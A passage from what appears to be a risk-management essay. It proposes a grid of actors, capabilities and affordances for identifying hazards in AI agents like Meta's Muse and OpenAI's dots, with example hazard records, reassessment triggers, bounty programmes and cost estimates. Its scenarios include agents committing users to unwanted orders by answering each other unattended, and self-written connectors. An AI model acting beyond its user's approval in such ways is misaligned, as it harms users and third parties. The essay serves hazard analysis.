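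A team that had written only "low risk" beside the cell would have no reason to look at it again. If the team records its full reason for each exclusion, someone can search the reasons for "sign in" and reopen the matches within minutes. A reviewer can also dispute a specific claim, for instance by pointing out that two engineers have been testing with their own cards.

### Three completed records

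The records follow the form that ISO recommends for machines, with a row for the people exposed, who for a machine include passers-by.

| | Unread approval | Fraud by a user | Another company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | hurried user, operating websites, payment card | user who means harm, writing persuasively, email | another company's agent, working unattended, email |
| Hazard | The agent can spend the user's money | The agent can write convincing messages to strangers and send them | The agent can make commitments in the user's name |
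| Hazardous situation | The user approves orders on a phone without reading them | A stranger receives a message that tells a false story | The agent and a supplier's ordering agent answer each other, and no person reads along |
| Hazardous event | The agent picks the wrong date for a non-refundable flight, and the user approves it | The stranger believes the story and sends money | The supplier's agent takes a polite confirmation for a new order |
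| Harm | The fare is lost, and perhaps the user misses a funeral | Loss of savings, and distress | A debt for goods nobody wanted |
| People exposed | The user and anyone travelling with them | Anyone with an email address | The user, the supplier, and customers who go short |
| Existing measures | Approval before each payment | Usage policy, monitoring of accounts | Approval before payments, which does not cover orders on invoice |

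**The unread approval.** The only measure in place depends on the user reading the approval request, but this hazard record covers the case where they don't. Muse, Meta's competing agent, also requires approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The article points out that an order for the wrong shoe size can still show a plausible total, because the price is right.

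Suppose the agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 is wrong. A user who approves everything then accepts about seven wrong requests a year. Asking more often would probably make people read each request less carefully. Under ISO's order of measures, the preferred fixes are refundable fares by default and a spending limit. One payment route for Muse uses a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. This prevents overspending, but the agent can still book a flight for the wrong day if the user approves it.

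Saved logins prolong the effect of a careless tap. A dot stays signed in until the session expires, so the user approves the login once rather than at every visit.

**Fraud by a user.** Asking the user for approval doesn't prevent fraud by that user, because the fraudster approves every step. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps keep Muse from doing things online that its user hasn't approved. This protects the user, not the victim of the fraud. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta also uses other models to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Such a check could stop some fraud, although a fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one.

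A limit on the affordance, such as letting each account write to only 20 new people a day, does not depend on reading the messages. A fraudster who wanted to reach 10,000 people would need one account for 500 days or 500 accounts for one day. Few ordinary users would notice the limit. It would not stop someone who spends months deceiving a single lonely person, so this record would stay open.

**Another company's agent.** In this record, the user's agent politely confirms a delivery. The supplier's agent responds by booking another order and sending a notice, which the user's agent also confirms. The supplier bills by invoice, so the user's agent makes no payment and never asks for approval. Neither agent is faulty, and either company could test its own for months without seeing the problem.

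Developers have begun to examine such contacts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "unintended engagement with external agent messages". Dots run on that model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). For the record above, it might be enough to have the agent wait for its user after three automatic replies in one exchange.

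### Events that reopen the assessment

For a machine, ISO suggests reviewing the assessment once the design is final, when a prototype exists, and after people have used the machine. A press then changes little for years, but an agent changes more often, so its developer should decide in advance which events call for a new assessment.

- **A new tool.** Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported on 13 November that a new Wallet feature would let OpenAI's agents make purchases. With it, a dot can pay at a checkout with a saved card, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Wallet Lets Dots Pay at Checkout* (2026). Saved logins followed 19 days later.
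- **A new model version.** The tools may stay the same while every capability changes, so the team has to go through the whole grid again.
- **Wider access.** Muse opened to iOS and Android users in the United States on 8 September and reached Britain, including through WhatsApp, 11 weeks later. Wider access adds no cells, but it changes who the users are and how many people each record exposes.

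Two of these events can coincide. OpenAI gave dots saved logins on the same day that it opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan, so new users got the new tool with no experience of the old ones.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) attach each risk to a part of the system, such as the model, its training data, the prompt or the context of use. This saves work when a company puts the same model to a new use, because it already knows the model's risks and only has to identify those of the new use and context. In the grid, most of the 240 old decisions therefore still hold when a new tool is added. The exceptions are decisions whose reasons mention the absence of that tool, like the one about betting sites.

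A trigger also needs a date, but some tools don't have one. Muse can write its own connectors to any service that offers a suitable interface, and Sheasha says it "builds its own tools, and edits itself". A developer cannot screen 48 cells each time an agent writes itself a connector overnight. The developer could treat "any service with an interface" as one very broad affordance, like the browser, and limit self-made connectors to reading data until the user or the developer approves other actions. Meta already makes this distinction for email, where permission to read does not include permission to send.

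### Reports from other companies, and reviewers

Machine designers learn about misuse by talking to users, and a model developer needs similar contact with downstream providers. Piorkowski and colleagues note that knowledge about an AI system is spread across many roles, and that people leave as the project progresses. They want the people who know each part best to identify its risks while that knowledge is still available.

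A downstream provider's report could be short, listing the tools it has added, the misuse it has seen, what nearly went wrong, and which cell this belongs to. Companies may hesitate to report embarrassing incidents to a supplier that also sells competing products. The developer could make reports a condition of the licence and share the results, without names, with all its customers. For hazards like the runaway orders, the channel also has to reach the companies behind the other agents, even though those companies have no contract with the developer.

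The finished list should include a date and an estimate of how many hazards it is missing, which could come from comparing lists made by two separate teams. Without that estimate, a reader might assume that a list of 50 records is complete.

Reviewers must be able to add a hazard that the developer left out. The developer could not delete the new entry, and could dispute it only by writing a reason beside it. Under this rule, any of the four outside assessors that OpenAI let in in November could add an entry about gambling, for example.

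Outsiders can also help identify hazards. Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws in Muse, and it opened the programme to everyone on launch day. A successful prompt injection (an attack through hidden instructions) that affects one user earns up to $130,000. That prize rewards new examples of a hazard already on Meta's list. A smaller prize for reporting a hazard not on the list would cost little and might teach the developer more.

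### Where the grid fails

One way to test the grid is to check whether known cases fit in it. The July breach fits in the cell for the developer's staff, finding ways round obstacles, and a cloud computer. This is weak evidence, because the breach is why the grid includes staff among the actors.

A better test of the grid is a complaint that was not used to build it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports the concern that Muse may expose the private data of people who have never signed up, since 3.9 billion Meta users could add details about their friends, family and contacts to its memory. The grid has a cell for this too (hurried user, researching people, memory), but the user need not be careless. Someone who mentions a friend's illness while asking the agent to plan the friend's birthday is using it as intended. A team looking for misbehaviour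 could overlook the cell, so the first actor should be "any user, including a hurried or careless one".

Even then, the harm may look trivial, because each friend loses only a little privacy. Similarly, if the agent chose shops so badly that people paid 50 cents too much per purchase, nobody would complain, but at ten million purchases a day they would lose $5 million. Such totals are easy to miss because each cell describes one route to harm for one person or a few. The team can partly correct for this by recording the number of people exposed in every record and adding up small harms across records. It would still miss some losses that no single purchase causes, such as the gradual loss of customers by shops that agents rarely choose.

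Unknown capabilities are a harder problem. If the model has an ability nobody has noticed, 30 cells are missing, and careful work on the other 240 won't reveal them. The team can instead ask what the worst outcome would be for each actor and affordance, whatever the agent's capabilities. That takes 6 × 5 = 30 questions. For the payment card, the worst outcome is a loss up to the spending limit. For an unrestricted browser, the harm is almost unbounded, which is a good argument for restricting it.

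The grid also covers affordances one at a time, while many harms need two. Many websites verify identity by emailing a code, so an agent with both saved logins and email access could pass a check intended for a person. Five affordances form ten pairs, which would add 480 cells, and a sixth affordance would add another 240 pair cells and 48 of its own. It takes less work to ask, for each cell that gets a record, which other affordance would make the harm worse. Longer chains of events need a method such as STPA.

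### What it would cost

The following rates are guesses. A team of three that spends five minutes on each cell needs 20 hours to screen the grid. If 80 cells remain after screening and merge into 50 records, and each record takes the team half a day, the total is about 27 working days for the team, or roughly 80 person-days. Including every pair of affordances would triple the screening time, which adds five days for the team, not counting work on any new records.

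A new tool would take four hours to screen and, with ten new records, about five and a half days in all. The team could only just keep up with two tools in 19 days, and would fall behind if a new model version arrived in the same month.

These figures do not include tests, risk estimates or repairs, which cost far more. At SaferAI's price of $10,000 for one expert-based risk model, 50 records would cost $500,000, and at eight weeks each, most would be out of date before the team had finished. A developer would model only a handful of records this way and give the others a rough score. The 80 person-days cost very little compared with building a frontier model. Developers will probably find it harder to hold back a finished feature for a week while three people complete a table.

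Adding people would not necessarily speed this up. The ISO guide warns that a large team can lose focus or struggle to agree, and it makes one leader responsible for planning, work and documentation.

### Other proposals

The method of Piorkowski and colleagues starts from a stated use, which the grid cannot do. Like McDermid and colleagues, they argue that the use determines which risks matter. Their method suits an airline's chatbot better than the grid does, because it discards irrelevant risks early. It helps much less with an agent "built to handle everything", and they acknowledge that the huge number of possible uses makes it hard to tell which details of a use matter. The two methods could be used together if the model developer filled in the grid and downstream providers selected the records relevant to their own products.

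Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues (2025) propose a much broader procedure in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, with four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Developers identify risks by reviewing the literature, by red teaming without a fixed list of targets, and by modelling how each risk could lead to harm. They then decide how much risk they will tolerate and translate this into pairs of indicators, one measuring danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other measuring protection. Once the danger indicator reaches a set level, the protection indicator must reach its own set level.

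The grid covers only the first of these parts. It sets no level of tolerable risk, so a developer could fill in all 240 cells honestly and release the agent regardless of the results. But it does record where nobody has looked, whereas a literature review and a red team produce only a list of what people found. The grid's worst gap is that capabilities may be missing from its own list, and open-ended red teaming is the best available way to find them.

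The proposals also differ on timing. Campos and colleagues want developers to do much of the work before the final training run, when changing course is still easy, much as ISO prefers changes at the design stage. At that point, the developer may not yet know which tools the agent will have. A developer could begin with the 48 pairs of actor and capability, using predicted capabilities, and revisit them each time the product gains an affordance.
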